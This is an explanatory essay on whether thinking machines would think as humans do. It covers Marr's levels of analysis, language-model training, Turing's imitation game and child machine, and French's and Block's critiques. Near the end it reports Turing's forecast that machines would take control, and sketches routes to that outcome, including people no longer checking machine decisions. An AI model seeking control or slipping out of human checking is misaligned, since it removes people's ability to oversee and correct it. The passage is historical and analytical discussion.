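# Would thinking machines think as humans do? Turing's question and the limits of the human analogy

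## What would it mean for a machine to think as humans do?

Philosophers of artificial intelligence and cognitive scientists, who study how minds work, ask whether a thinking machine would think as people do. This is a separate question from whether machines can think at all, which the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced in 1950 with an imitation game. Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have given the question of human likeness practical importance. People who rely on these models have to guess how they will behave in untested situations, and the easiest guess is that they will behave as a person would.

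How good that guess is depends on what "as a person would" means. Suppose a child adds 47 and 38 on paper. The child adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, so the answer is 85. A pocket calculator also shows 85. Someone who says the calculator adds just like the child might mean that it gives the same answers, goes through the same steps, or adds for the same reasons.

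The calculator may do rather well if we compare steps. Pocket calculators mostly work directly in decimal digits, as the neuroscientist David Marr noted in *Vision* (1982), while general-purpose computers convert to binary. A laptop turns 47 and 38 into 101111 and 100110, adds them to get 1010101, and converts that back to 85. An older child may skip the column method, add 40 to 47 and take away 2. These methods all reach the same answer by different steps. The same steps can also lead to different answers. A child who is sure that seven and eight make 16 can follow the carrying method perfectly and arrive at 86.

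Thinking as humans do could also mean thinking for the same reasons. A child may add because a teacher set the sum, or to find out whether they can afford two comics. A calculator has no such reason, even if its circuits carry digits exactly as the child does. Two children may both want the teacher's praise, yet one adds in columns while the other loses count on their fingers and gets the wrong answer.

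A machine can therefore match humans in its answers, its steps or its motives without matching them in the other two. This is obvious with a calculator, but much easier to forget with a system that replies in fluent English, because a humanlike answer suggests humanlike reasoning, which in turn suggests a being that wants things.

### Marr's three levels

Marr, who studied vision, thought that even a complete description of neurons would leave out what the neurons were doing and why it was the right thing to do. He therefore proposed describing any information-processing device at three levels, and used a supermarket cash register as his example.

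The top level, which Marr called the computational theory, covers the task. The register adds. It adds, and does not multiply, because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for them in two piles makes no difference, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr held that these rules define addition. (That is slightly too strong. Arithmetic that wraps round from 99 to 0 obeys all four, though no shopkeeper would put up with it.)

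The middle level covers the algorithm, which is the steps that lead from input to output, and the representation those steps operate on. For a register, the representation is a way of writing numbers. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, XXXVII or 100101, and the notation affects which tasks are easy. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in decimal and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. In a brain or a neural network, a representation is a pattern of internal activity that carries information about something and that the system uses.

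The bottom level is the physical device, which is transistors in the cash register and a nervous system in the child. Marr pointed out that a child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the register. Algorithms can also run on odder materials. Two engineers built an unbeatable tic-tac-toe machine from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set for children.

In these terms, "same answers" is a claim about the task and "same steps" is a claim about the algorithm. Motives have no level of their own. Marr's top level includes a "why", but Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that this "why" concerns facts about the surroundings that make one computation suit the job and another not. One of their examples is a brainstem circuit that helps to move the eyes. It receives a signal for the eye's velocity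 and adds it up over time, because that is how velocity relates to position. This explanation doesn't require the circuit to have a motive.

Marr also stressed that the levels constrain one another only loosely, which is the most important point for comparing machines with people. Marr and a colleague, Tomaso Poggio, proposed two successive algorithms for stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Both algorithms rested on the same theory of the task, but experiments on human perception suggested that the brain uses something close to the second rather than the first. Such experiments can distinguish between algorithms because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits or given incomplete information. The fact that two systems both succeed at a task is little evidence that they use the same method.

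Similar behaviour doesn't guarantee a similar underlying process, which also limits what machines can teach us about people. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks? (2025)* applies this point to an old argument in cognitive science, that people must think by manipulating symbols according to rules because they behave as though they do. Neural networks now behave in similar ways, although nobody built such rules into them. This weakens the argument as a claim about the algorithms people use, but rules and symbols may still be the right description of the task.

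So a claim that two systems think alike has to specify both a level and a degree. Like the child who adds in columns, the laptop works from right to left and carries, though in binary. Its method is arguably closer to that child's than the older child's is, since the older child rounds to 40. People differ among themselves, so "as humans do" describes a range. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with birds, which all obey the same aerodynamics even though some species flap and others soar.

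### How developers make a language model

Ku and colleagues propose studying language models with Marr's levels, starting at the top level, which describes the task a system performs. They start there because developers specify the task they train a model on, so it is already known. The algorithm the model uses is not written by developers but produced by training, and it is spread across billions of numerical connection strengths, called weights.

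In pretraining, the first stage, developers gather an enormous body of text and have the network predict it one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Melanie Mitchell, who works on AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, explained on WBUR's radio series *Brainwaves* that after "this morning for breakfast, I ate", a bowl of oatmeal should get a high probability and a pile of children's blocks a very low one. The network gives a probability for every possible next token, and the training program compares these with the token that actually follows. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the right token, so the penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 6.9 if it was one in a thousand. The program then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats the process. According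 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. To generate text, a program draws a token from the network's probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and runs the network again.

The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's guide, distinguishes three ways of doing this:

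- Developers train the model on examples of good replies, which teach it form.
- They reward replies of the kind people prefer. A second network, trained on people's choices, often does the scoring. Verma calls what this teaches taste.
- They set tasks that a program can mark, such as a sum with a known answer or code that has to pass a test, and reward success.

Two of these methods, imitating examples and pleasing human judges, plainly make models more humanlike, at least on the surface. The third uses a program to check the result, so a strange route to the right answer scores as well as a familiar one. The routes a model tries first are presumably not very strange, though, because it has already been trained on a great deal of human text. Only evidence about the steps models take can settle how far the third method has moved them away from human ways of working.

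Anthropic gives a fairly typical account of training in its document on Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026. The training data were public material from the internet, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Post-training then aimed to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits values the company has written down, and paid workers helped by choosing between answers. "Trained on human text" is therefore only roughly true of current models, because machines generated some of the text.

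The last ingredient is time, which developers now give models by training them to write out their working before they answer. This text is called the chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates its effect with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and gave reasons for that answer. A model with one went through the riddle's lines, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. The chain of thought looks much like a person thinking aloud, but it is text that the model generates, and whether it records the computation that leads to the answer is a separate question.

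### What a model shares with a person

A language model and an educated adult have a good deal in common. The model has trained on much of what the adult has read, and on far more. They do many of the same jobs. They even loosely share some of the method, since people also predict the next word as they listen. Mitchell grants this, but thinks that people have a lot more going on, and adds that nobody understands very well how humans think. That last point deserves more weight than it usually gets, because researchers can only partly read the model's workings, and human thinking is no clearer.

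The systems in question are also very able, so a general lack of ability is not what separates them from people. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that AI has solved hundreds of long-standing problems since September. Anthropic's page on a newer model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes engineering work that runs for days.

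The Riemann proof is a good example of people having an answer without fully understanding the steps behind it. Two groups confirmed by computer within a day that the proof is correct, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Jonathan Keating, also at Oxford, had found that an earlier AI proof of a weaker result combined mostly familiar ideas in a way that people had not managed. His first impression was that the new proof works quite differently.

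Unlike a human, a language model has no body that can get hungry or be hurt, and no evolutionary history. Whatever dispositions it has come from training, whereas a child arrives at school with many already in place. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon et al., 2026) describes the difference in terms of practice: people learn to reason by handling things and taking part in a shared life with rules, while a model trained on text gets the written traces of that life without having taken part in it. A model also doesn't have a single continuous life. The same weights can serve many conversations at once, most of them unrelated, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can direct more than a thousand subordinate agents on one project.

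None of these differences proves that a model reasons differently from a person about, say, a tax form. They matter most obviously for motives, since hunger, fear and concern for one's future are closely tied to having a body and only one life. They matter less directly for the steps of reasoning, and perhaps hardly at all for the answers.

### Anthropomorphism and consciousness

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something without sufficient grounds. Freire and colleagues use the word more broadly, for treating a system as humanlike whether or not its design or behaviour warrants it. The narrower sense is more useful in an argument about evidence, because under the broader one even an accurate description of a machine could count as anthropomorphic.

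People readily attribute human thoughts and motives to things that aren't human. Freire and colleagues recall a classic experiment in which viewers watched simple geometric shapes move about and described a scene of pursuit, conflict and escape. Language encourages this even more, because until recently only people could keep up a varied conversation. When a machine is described in human terms, it helps to ask what kind of likeness is meant. "The model knows the capital of France" may mean only that it gives the right answer. "It worked that out" is a claim about the steps it took, and "it wants to help" is a claim about its motives. A transcript that justifies the first claim may not support the last. The opposite mistake, anthropocentric bias, is to deny that a system has an ability because it lacks the human form of it or fails for an unrelated reason.

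Consciousness is a separate question, because a machine could match people in its answers and its steps, and act on goals like theirs, and we could still ask whether it experiences anything. The two questions differ because the physical level of Marr's scheme hardly matters for arithmetic, where wood will do as well as silicon, but may matter a great deal for consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy (2026)*, a proposal for assessing consciousness in AI, keeps levels for behaviour and for algorithm but splits Marr's physical level into three: the causal structure of the device, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's dealings with its environment. According to functionalist theories, the right organisation is enough for experience whatever the material. Defenders of theories that tie experience to biology deny this, and they can accept every finding about how a language model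 reasons without changing their position.

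## What did Turing say about how machines would think?

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it within the first paragraph. To answer it, he wrote, one would have to define "machine" and "think". If ordinary usage determines what those words mean, an opinion poll could settle the question, which he considered absurd. Later in the paper he called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but in the next sentence he predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. So he didn't rule out applying the word to machines. He seems to have thought that arguing about it in 1950 was a waste of time, and he wanted a question that people could answer by experiment.

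### The imitation game

The game begins without a machine. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator, who may be of either sex, sits in another and knows them only as X and Y. Everyone types their messages, ideally on a teleprinter, so that voices don't reveal the players' sex. The interrogator questions both players and has to decide which is the man. The man tries to cause a mistake. Asked about his hair, he might reply that it is shingled, a women's style of the time, and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that the other player is lying, but the man can type the same thing.

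Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing replaced "Can machines think?" by asking whether interrogators would now go wrong as often as they had with the man and the woman. If the man fools interrogators in three games out of ten, the machine has to fool them at least that often to pass.

Some commentators have read this as a contest in pretending to be a woman, but the philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited the collection *The Essential Turing* (2004), thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted such a test. Later in the paper the machine's opponent is a man, and two years afterwards Turing said that the machine has to pretend to be a man.

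The later remark comes from a BBC radio discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). The other speakers were the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In this version of the test, a jury of people who are not experts on machines questions the players one at a time, and the machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of them.

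Turing's forecasts for the game were modest. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after only five minutes. Copeland notes that people sometimes report this backwards, as a prediction that the machine would win 70 per cent of the time. In the 1952 discussion, Newman suggested that a contest with no questions barred was a long way off. Turing agreed and said it would take at least a hundred years.

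Typed questions can cover almost any subject, including sonnets, sums and chess, while excluding what Turing thought irrelevant. He wrote that a machine shouldn't be penalised for doing badly in a beauty contest, any more than a man should be for losing a race against an aeroplane. On the radio, he said that nobody is interested in the fact that a brain has the consistency of cold porridge, and that it would be silly to argue that a machine can't think because it is hard and therefore isn't a brain.

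Turing was just as unwilling to ask what lay behind a good answer. Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that nobody can check this in other people either, and that we rely on "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Examiners question candidates about a poem to find out whether they understand it or have only learnt it parrot-fashion. Turing imagined a machine being questioned in this way about a sonnet it had written, which began "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

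Newman noted that a computer could find the trains from London to Manchester by checking whether each train in the timetable called at both places, a dull, plodding method that a traveller wouldn't use. But if he had understood the test properly, he said in the 1952 discussion, "you are not allowed to go behind the scenes and criticise the method". In the example of the child and the calculator, the test would compare their answers and ignore the steps they took.

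### The objection he called very strong

In the second section of his 1950 paper, Turing considered the objection that the game is too hard on the machine. He wrote that a man who tried to pass for a machine would do very poorly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. This wouldn't show that the man couldn't think. Turing then asked whether a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Such a machine could lose the game because it thought differently from a person.

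Turing called this objection "a very strong one," but wrote that we need not be troubled by it if somebody can build a machine that plays the game satisfactorily.

Turing's reply is logically sound, though it may look like a dodge. The objection describes a machine that thinks but plays the game badly. Such a machine would refute the claim that everything that thinks can play well. Turing needed only the claim that everything that plays well thinks, which the machine doesn't contradict. Copeland compares success in the game with spontaneous breathing. Someone who breathes spontaneously is alive, but a person can be alive without doing so. Likewise, success is arguably sufficient for thinking, but it isn't necessary. We therefore can't tell from failure alone whether a machine is stupid or only thinks differently from humans.

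Even "sufficient" is a little stronger than what Turing said. He called the game a criterion for thinking, but in the 1952 discussion he declined to define thinking. If he had to, he said, he could say only that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He proposed calling the machines that pass "Grade A" machines, so as not to beg the question. He said that whether machines can pass was not the same question as whether they think, but was near enough for the purpose.

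The reply gives us grounds for saying that a successful machine thinks, but not that it thinks as we do. A machine might reason in a way very different from ours and still predict people well enough to type what a person would have typed. In his next paragraph, Turing considered a related possibility, that the machine's best strategy might be something other than imitating a man. He doubted that this would make much difference, and assumed that the best strategy was to give the answers a man would naturally give. Any evidence that a machine reached its humanlike answers by humanlike steps therefore has to come from outside the game.

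One shouldn't read too much into the wording of a single sentence, though. Ball observes in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* that Turing's playful paper has become a sober benchmark of progress in AI. Turing's friend Robin Gandy, whom Copeland quotes, thought the paper was meant less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than as propaganda. He remembered Turing reading passages aloud, always with a smile and sometimes with a giggle.

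### The line from the film

Many people know a different version of this argument from the 2014 film *The Imitation Game*, in which a detective asks Turing whether machines can think. Turing's character calls this a stupid question, saying that of course machines can't think as people do, because they are different from people. He finds it more interesting to ask whether something that thinks differently from you is therefore not thinking. He points out that people differ too, since one likes strawberries and another is allergic to pollen, and asks why we shouldn't accept such differences in brains of copper and steel. A VICE article on the making of the film places the speech after Turing's arrest for homosexual acts.

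Turing didn't write the speech, and he never said that machines can't think as people do. He raised the possibility that they might think differently as an objection to his own test, then set it aside. He replaced the question of whether machines think with one about how often interrogators make mistakes, not one about how machines think. His new question could be answered without knowing how the machine works.

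The character also reasons rather differently from Turing, since in the film machines think differently because they are made differently. Turing warned against drawing this kind of conclusion from materials. He wrote that people attached importance to the fact that computers and nervous systems are both electrical, but that Charles Babbage had planned an entirely mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, and all digital computers are in a sense equivalent. Electricity was therefore a very superficial similarity, and anyone looking for similarities should look for "mathematical analogies of function". By the same reasoning, copper and steel are a superficial difference and don't show that a machine thinks differently from a person.

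The film also mistakenly calls the paper "The Imitation Game", which is the heading of the paper's first section. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has studied the radio scripts, sharply criticizes the film's treatment of the test. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, she notes that the film won an Academy Award for its screenplay but hardly features the test.

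### The child machine

Turing used a human model to plan how to build a machine that could play the imitation game well, partly because of the amount of programming involved. He thought the game required roughly a billion digits of program. He produced about a thousand a day, so sixty people working steadily at his rate would need about fifty years, if nothing went into the waste-paper basket. He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

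Turing suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He reasoned that an adult's mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, so that something like it would be easy to program. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, likening the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation.

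The machine couldn't have quite the same schooling as a child. It would have no legs, so nobody could ask it to fill the coal scuttle, and the other children would make fun of it. Turing didn't think this mattered much, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education needs only some means of two-way communication. According to Proudfoot's *Child Machines* (2017), Turing believed that a child, human or machine, becomes intelligent only through education.

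Turing had argued for this in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*. He wrote that it would be unfair to expect a machine straight from the factory to compete with a university graduate, who has had twenty years of contact with other people. He thought that large parts of an infant's cortex have no settled function until training gives them one. He pointed out that French and English people speak different languages because of their training, not because the language areas of their brains developed differently.

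That is true of French and English, but it doesn't show that the notebook starts out blank. Any infant can learn either language, perhaps because all infants are born with much the same equipment for learning language. If a child's mind starts with a great deal of mechanism, then a machine with different mechanism could learn to give the same answers from the same lessons but arrive at them quite differently. The plan depends on there being little mechanism to copy, which Turing described as a hope.

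Turing was also willing to extend particular human mental processes to machines. In the 1952 discussion he imagined someone failing to see why "not not green" means green, until a friend says that it is like crossing the road and then crossing back. Turing guessed that the brain saves parts by using the same ones for two sets of ideas with the same logical pattern, so the road example reaches a part of the brain that the "nots" couldn't. If analogy works mechanically in some such way, he said, a digital computer could do the same. Jefferson objected that nobody had an explanation in terms of cells and fibres. Turing admitted that he had left a great deal to the imagination.

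In a 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said that trying to make a thinking machine would help greatly in finding out how we think ourselves. This makes most sense if the machine's thinking is at least somewhat like ours. A failed attempt might also help, though less, by showing what was missing from our account of ourselves.

### Mistakes, acted and learned

In one of the specimen exchanges in Turing's 1950 paper, the questioner asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds, the answer is 105621. The correct total is 105721. Forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column into the hundreds would produce exactly this error. Turing doesn't mention the slip, and he doesn't say whether a person or a machine is answering.

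Further on, he explains why a machine might give such an answer. Perfect arithmetic would give it away, so a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes to confuse the interrogator. In a radio broadcast, he also allowed it to pause before answering and to misspell words. These mistakes would only imitate human ones. A program that adds correctly and then changes a digit may give the same answer as a child, but it hasn't worked out the sum in anything like the way the child did.

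But he also expected machines to make genuine mistakes. He wrote that a machine can draw a false conclusion while working exactly as its designers intended. For instance, if it forms general rules from experience, some of them will be wrong. He connected this with learning. In the printed text, "human fallibility" is likely to be "omitted" from a machine that learns, but he presumably meant that fallibility would appear without special coaching, since his reason is that learnt processes never produce complete certainty of result.

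In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, another radio talk from 1951, Turing held that mathematicians' mistakes are an unavoidable consequence of their power to hit on entirely new methods. He said his machines would also sometimes make mistakes and sometimes say new and interesting things. This is a much deeper likeness to humans than a faked mistake in a sum, because both the errors and the ideas would come from the way the machine works. Its errors still needn't be the ones people make, since two fallible learners can go wrong in quite different places.

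### What the teacher doesn't know

Turing did not expect the people who made and taught such machines to understand them very well. He wanted the game to be open to machines that work even if their engineers can't satisfactorily describe how. He wrote that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he compared giving a machine its program with planting a seed, which grows whether or not the gardener understands germination.

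In the *Heretical Theory* talk, Turing even proposed that the schoolmaster who educates the machine should have no detailed knowledge of its inner workings, and that the mechanic who built it could repair it but not teach it. This was to prevent cheating, since someone who knew the workings could design lessons that assembled a ready-made structure in the machine. Turing thought that would be almost as bad as hiding a man inside it.

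Turing had tried for himself how far behaviour can reveal a mechanism. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its response to a number they hadn't tried. The program used only a thousand units of storage, so the difficulty doesn't come from its size.

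The machine's hidden process may or may not resemble a person's, since nobody could see either one. Not knowing how a machine works can also make it look cleverer than it is. In 1948 Turing called intelligence an emotional concept, because we stop seeing it in a thing once we can explain and predict what it does.

Turing did see that what happens inside a system can be described in more than one way. At a philosophy seminar in Manchester in October 1949, he gave the example of doing an addition sum on the blackboard. A person can work consciously towards the solution or follow a habitual routine, while the neural mechanism operates unconsciously. According to the rough notes of the meeting, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, he said that the method and the neural mechanism were different and should be kept separate. Marr's distinction between the algorithm and the physical device is much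 the same.

### Strawberries and tobacco

Turing was most definite that machines would differ from humans in their bodies and tastes. When people told him that no machine would ever enjoy strawberries and cream, he replied that perhaps somebody could make one that did, but the attempt would be idiotic. He thought the missing taste mattered only because it contributed to other disabilities. His example was that a person and a machine would find it harder to share the kind of friendliness that two people of the same race might have. He seems to have thought that people become friends partly by enjoying the same things, and that a machine may be left out however well it reasons.

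The machine in the *Heretical Theory* talk has no hands or feet, doesn't need to eat and has no desire to smoke. It mostly plays chess and Go, and possibly bridge. Turing hoped that nobody would put much effort into giving machines human bodies, because he thought the results would have "something like the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers".

Jefferson thought the gap went deeper. In the 1952 discussion, he argued that hunger, fatigue, sex and worries about tax affect how people think, while a machine performs its tasks with a quite inhuman absence of distracting thoughts. Turing took a position in between. He said he had no plans to teach a machine to throw temperamental scenes, but some such effects would probably arise as a by-product of teaching, and its teachers would want to curb them. These effects would be "distinctly different from the corresponding human ones, but recognisable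 as variations on them". He thought the machine would have to do quite a bit of acting in a strict imitation test, but the resemblance might be quite impressive in a looser comparison.

This is probably his clearest statement of how humanlike he expected a machine's inner life to be. But it is about emotional displays, and he offered no evidence for it beyond his general view of teaching.

### Purpose, pleasure and control

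The Manchester seminar also discussed whether one can "put a purpose into a machine". Turing answered that trial and error could do it, and described purpose as the use of previous combinations plus trial and error. The notes are terse, but he seems to have meant that a machine which tries things, keeps what works and builds on it will behave as if it were aiming at something. This explains how a machine could come to have a purpose, but not which purpose it would have or whether a human being would share it.

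In *Intelligent Machinery*, he had already designed a machine that worked along these lines. It moves through numbered situations, following a table that lists what to do in each. Some entries start out uncertain, and when the machine reaches one, it picks one of two options at random and enters its choice tentatively. A pain signal cancels all the tentative entries, while a pleasure signal makes them permanent. Turing suggested that anyone working through this by hand should write tentative entries in pencil and definite ones in ink.

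Turing managed to turn a paper version of the machine, with some extra memory, into a general-purpose computer. He began the training with a long period of continuous "pain", a signal that cancels entries in a table, while he watched what the machine did and worked out its structure. He admitted that this was not much like teaching a child. In 1950 he explained that a punishment signal makes the events that led up to it less likely to recur and a reward signal makes them more likely, and that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". Developers who reward a language model during post-training rely on the same broad principle.

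Turing thought that rewards and punishments were not enough to teach a machine, because each one conveys so little information. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. So the machine also needed an "unemotional" channel for receiving orders. Suppose the machine stores as an established fact that everything its teacher says is true. If the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine may infer that this order is also well established, and it is built to act on any order with that status. It would do the homework without a child's possible motives of pleasing the teacher or staying out of trouble.

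By 1951 Turing was describing something more like acquired wants. The machine in the *Heretical Theory* talk makes a choice by looking up similar situations in its memory and checking whether the outcome was good or bad. A schoolmaster teaches it which outcomes are good or bad using two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In time the machine would treat other conditions as desirable because they had constantly accompanied pleasure. It might also find signs of the schoolmaster's anger so ominous that he no longer needed to "apply the cane". On this account, the machine's wants would depend on what its teacher had rewarded, so they could be quite human if the teacher wished, though they would not have to be.

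In the 1952 discussion, Braithwaite doubted that a machine could learn as people do without appetites of its own. He argued that people learn from whatever they attend to, and they attend to what interests them, which depends largely on their appetites, desires and instincts. A machine that was only given set problems would never learn in such a varied way. He thought it might even need something like fear, to switch it to more careful processing when its surroundings became too hostile. But Newman said that if a machine could imitate the way a mathematician suddenly pounces on an idea, nobody would deny that it was starting to think, whether or not it had appetites. Braithwaite himself said that appetites were not properly the concern of that evening's discussion, but there has since been a large debate about what a thinking machine would want.

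Turing's best-known remark about the future comes at the end of the *Heretical Theory* talk. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. So he thought we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Readers still disagree about how serious he was being.

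Turing gave no motive for the takeover. His reasons concern what the machines could do: they would be more capable than us, would last longer and could learn from one another. He said that they wouldn't die, but didn't claim that they would mind dying. A machine could end up in control because it wanted power, because its teacher had rewarded it for winning, or because people found its decisions better than their own and stopped checking them. Turing didn't choose between these explanations. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he allowed that we might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that we would still feel greatly humbled as a species. He added that we would feel the same if the pig or the rat overtook us, but that we no longer worry about this because we have lived with them for so long without their getting much cleverer.

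## Does passing for human show human-like thinking?

If a machine plays the imitation game well, Turing's argument gives us a reason to say that it thinks. Whether we can also conclude that it thinks as we do depends on how many kinds of machine could play well. We would learn a great deal from seeing a machine pass if only something with a human sort of mind could do it, but very little if almost anything could, given enough stored text or a good enough disguise. Turing's critics have defended both views.

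### The Seagull Test

Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, imagines a Nordic island where the only known flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight. They can't define it as moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, or as having wings and feathers, because penguins have both. So they adopt a test in which one radar screen tracks a real seagull and another tracks the supposed flying machine. If they can never tell which is which, they count the machine as flying. The test correctly rules out bullets and soap bubbles, but it also rules out helicopters, bats and hummingbirds, and perhaps even seagulls from anywhere else.

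French agreed with Turing that anything able to pass the imitation game would be intelligent, just as anything able to pass the Seagull Test would fly. But he objected that the game detects only human intelligence. Turing had set aside a similar objection, assuming that somebody could build a machine that played well. French thought nobody would do so in the foreseeable future, because the machine would need to have experienced the world as people do.

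He argued for this with what he called subcognitive questions, whose answers depend on associations that people form unconsciously over a lifetime. For example, people recognize "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". An interrogator could measure such effects in a sample of people the day before the game, give both players the same task, and identify the human as the player whose results were closer to the sample's average.

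French also offers ordinary-looking questions, because someone might object that reaction times have little to do with intelligence. The interrogator could ask the players to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal. French thinks it is an awful name because it calls up "ugly", "blob" and "bog". He thinks "Flugly" would be a bad name for a glamorous film star but a rather sweet one for a teddy bear, since it suggests "snugly" and "cuddly", and for a teddy bear even "ugly" brings the Ugly Duckling to mind. The interrogator could also ask the players to rate pens as weapons, grand pianos as wheelbarrows or dry leaves as hiding places. French would give dry leaves about 4 out of 10 because children hide in piles of them, though no definition of dry leaves mentions this.

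Programmers couldn't enter all these associations by hand, and questioners could always make up new words to ask about. French concluded that a machine without our experience of the world would fail the test. If he was right, a machine that passed would need a network of associations much like ours, and that network would be good evidence that it reached its answers by similar steps.

Under this scoring, however, a machine that always gave the average answer would beat almost any real person, and the interrogator would pick the machine as the human. Every human player has quirks that move some answers away from the average. Someone who was once bitten by a dog called Flugly, for example, will give that name a low mark for a teddy bear.

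### Counting words

*Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) showed how a program without a body could estimate such answers. Turney assumed that words which often appear near each other are associated in people's minds. The strength of the association between words *a* and *b* is log₂ [*p*(*a* and *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))], where *p* is the probability of finding a word, or both words together, in a text. The score is zero if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and it rises by one each time that rate doubles. To compare several candidates with the same word, it is enough to calculate what share of the texts containing each candidate also contain the word. Turney got his counts from AltaVista, a search engine that then covered about 350 million English web pages.

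"Flugly" isn't a real word, so Turney searched for capitalized words beginning with "Flu". Among 508,833 pages that mentioned both "teddy" and "bear", 421 had such a word within ten words of "bear". The count was 4 out of 21,682 for accountants on pages that mentioned movies, and 1 out of 12,216 for glamorous actresses. Turney had decided beforehand to score the lowest share 1 and the highest 10, with the rest in proportion between them. "Flugly" therefore scored 1 for an actress, 2 for an accountant in a W. C. Fields film and 10 for a teddy bear, the order French had suggested. According to Turney, French seemed to agree that the program's answers were humanlike.

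The experiment is rather weak. The order of the actress and the accountant depends on five web pages, and many of the 421 results for bears probably referred to bears named Fluffy. Turney also chose the search terms himself, although he allowed only one try at each question. His method had done better on a more reliable test, 80 synonym questions from an English exam for foreign students. It got 74 per cent right, while applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5 per cent.

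Still, Turney had found the weak point in French's argument. People who have hidden in leaves write about it, and a program can pick up the association from their writing without having had the experience. Language models do this on a far larger scale, since pretraining consists of learning to predict words from their context. When Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the imitation game with such models, questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to expose the machine. Their interrogators didn't poll people beforehand, so this wasn't French's test in its strictest form, but the result is the opposite of what he would have expected.

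If a machine can get human associations from text, as Turney replied, the game is easier to pass, and passing is much weaker evidence that the machine follows human-like steps. Turney agreed with French that the game is too demanding as a test of intelligence, since a truly alien intellect would fail it. A recent Policy Forum article in *Science* makes a similar criticism. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary by the Cambridge research centre CHIA, the article argues that the test's focus on human-like intelligence still influences debate about advanced AI, years after researchers largely dropped the test as a benchmark.

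### A machine with the intelligence of a toaster

In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argued against Turing's test by describing a machine that could hold any conversation sensibly without being intelligent at all.

English has a finite number of words, so two people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Suppose, as Block does, that a large and clever team lists all those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps as a particular person would, and stores the list in a machine. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on for the rest of the hour.

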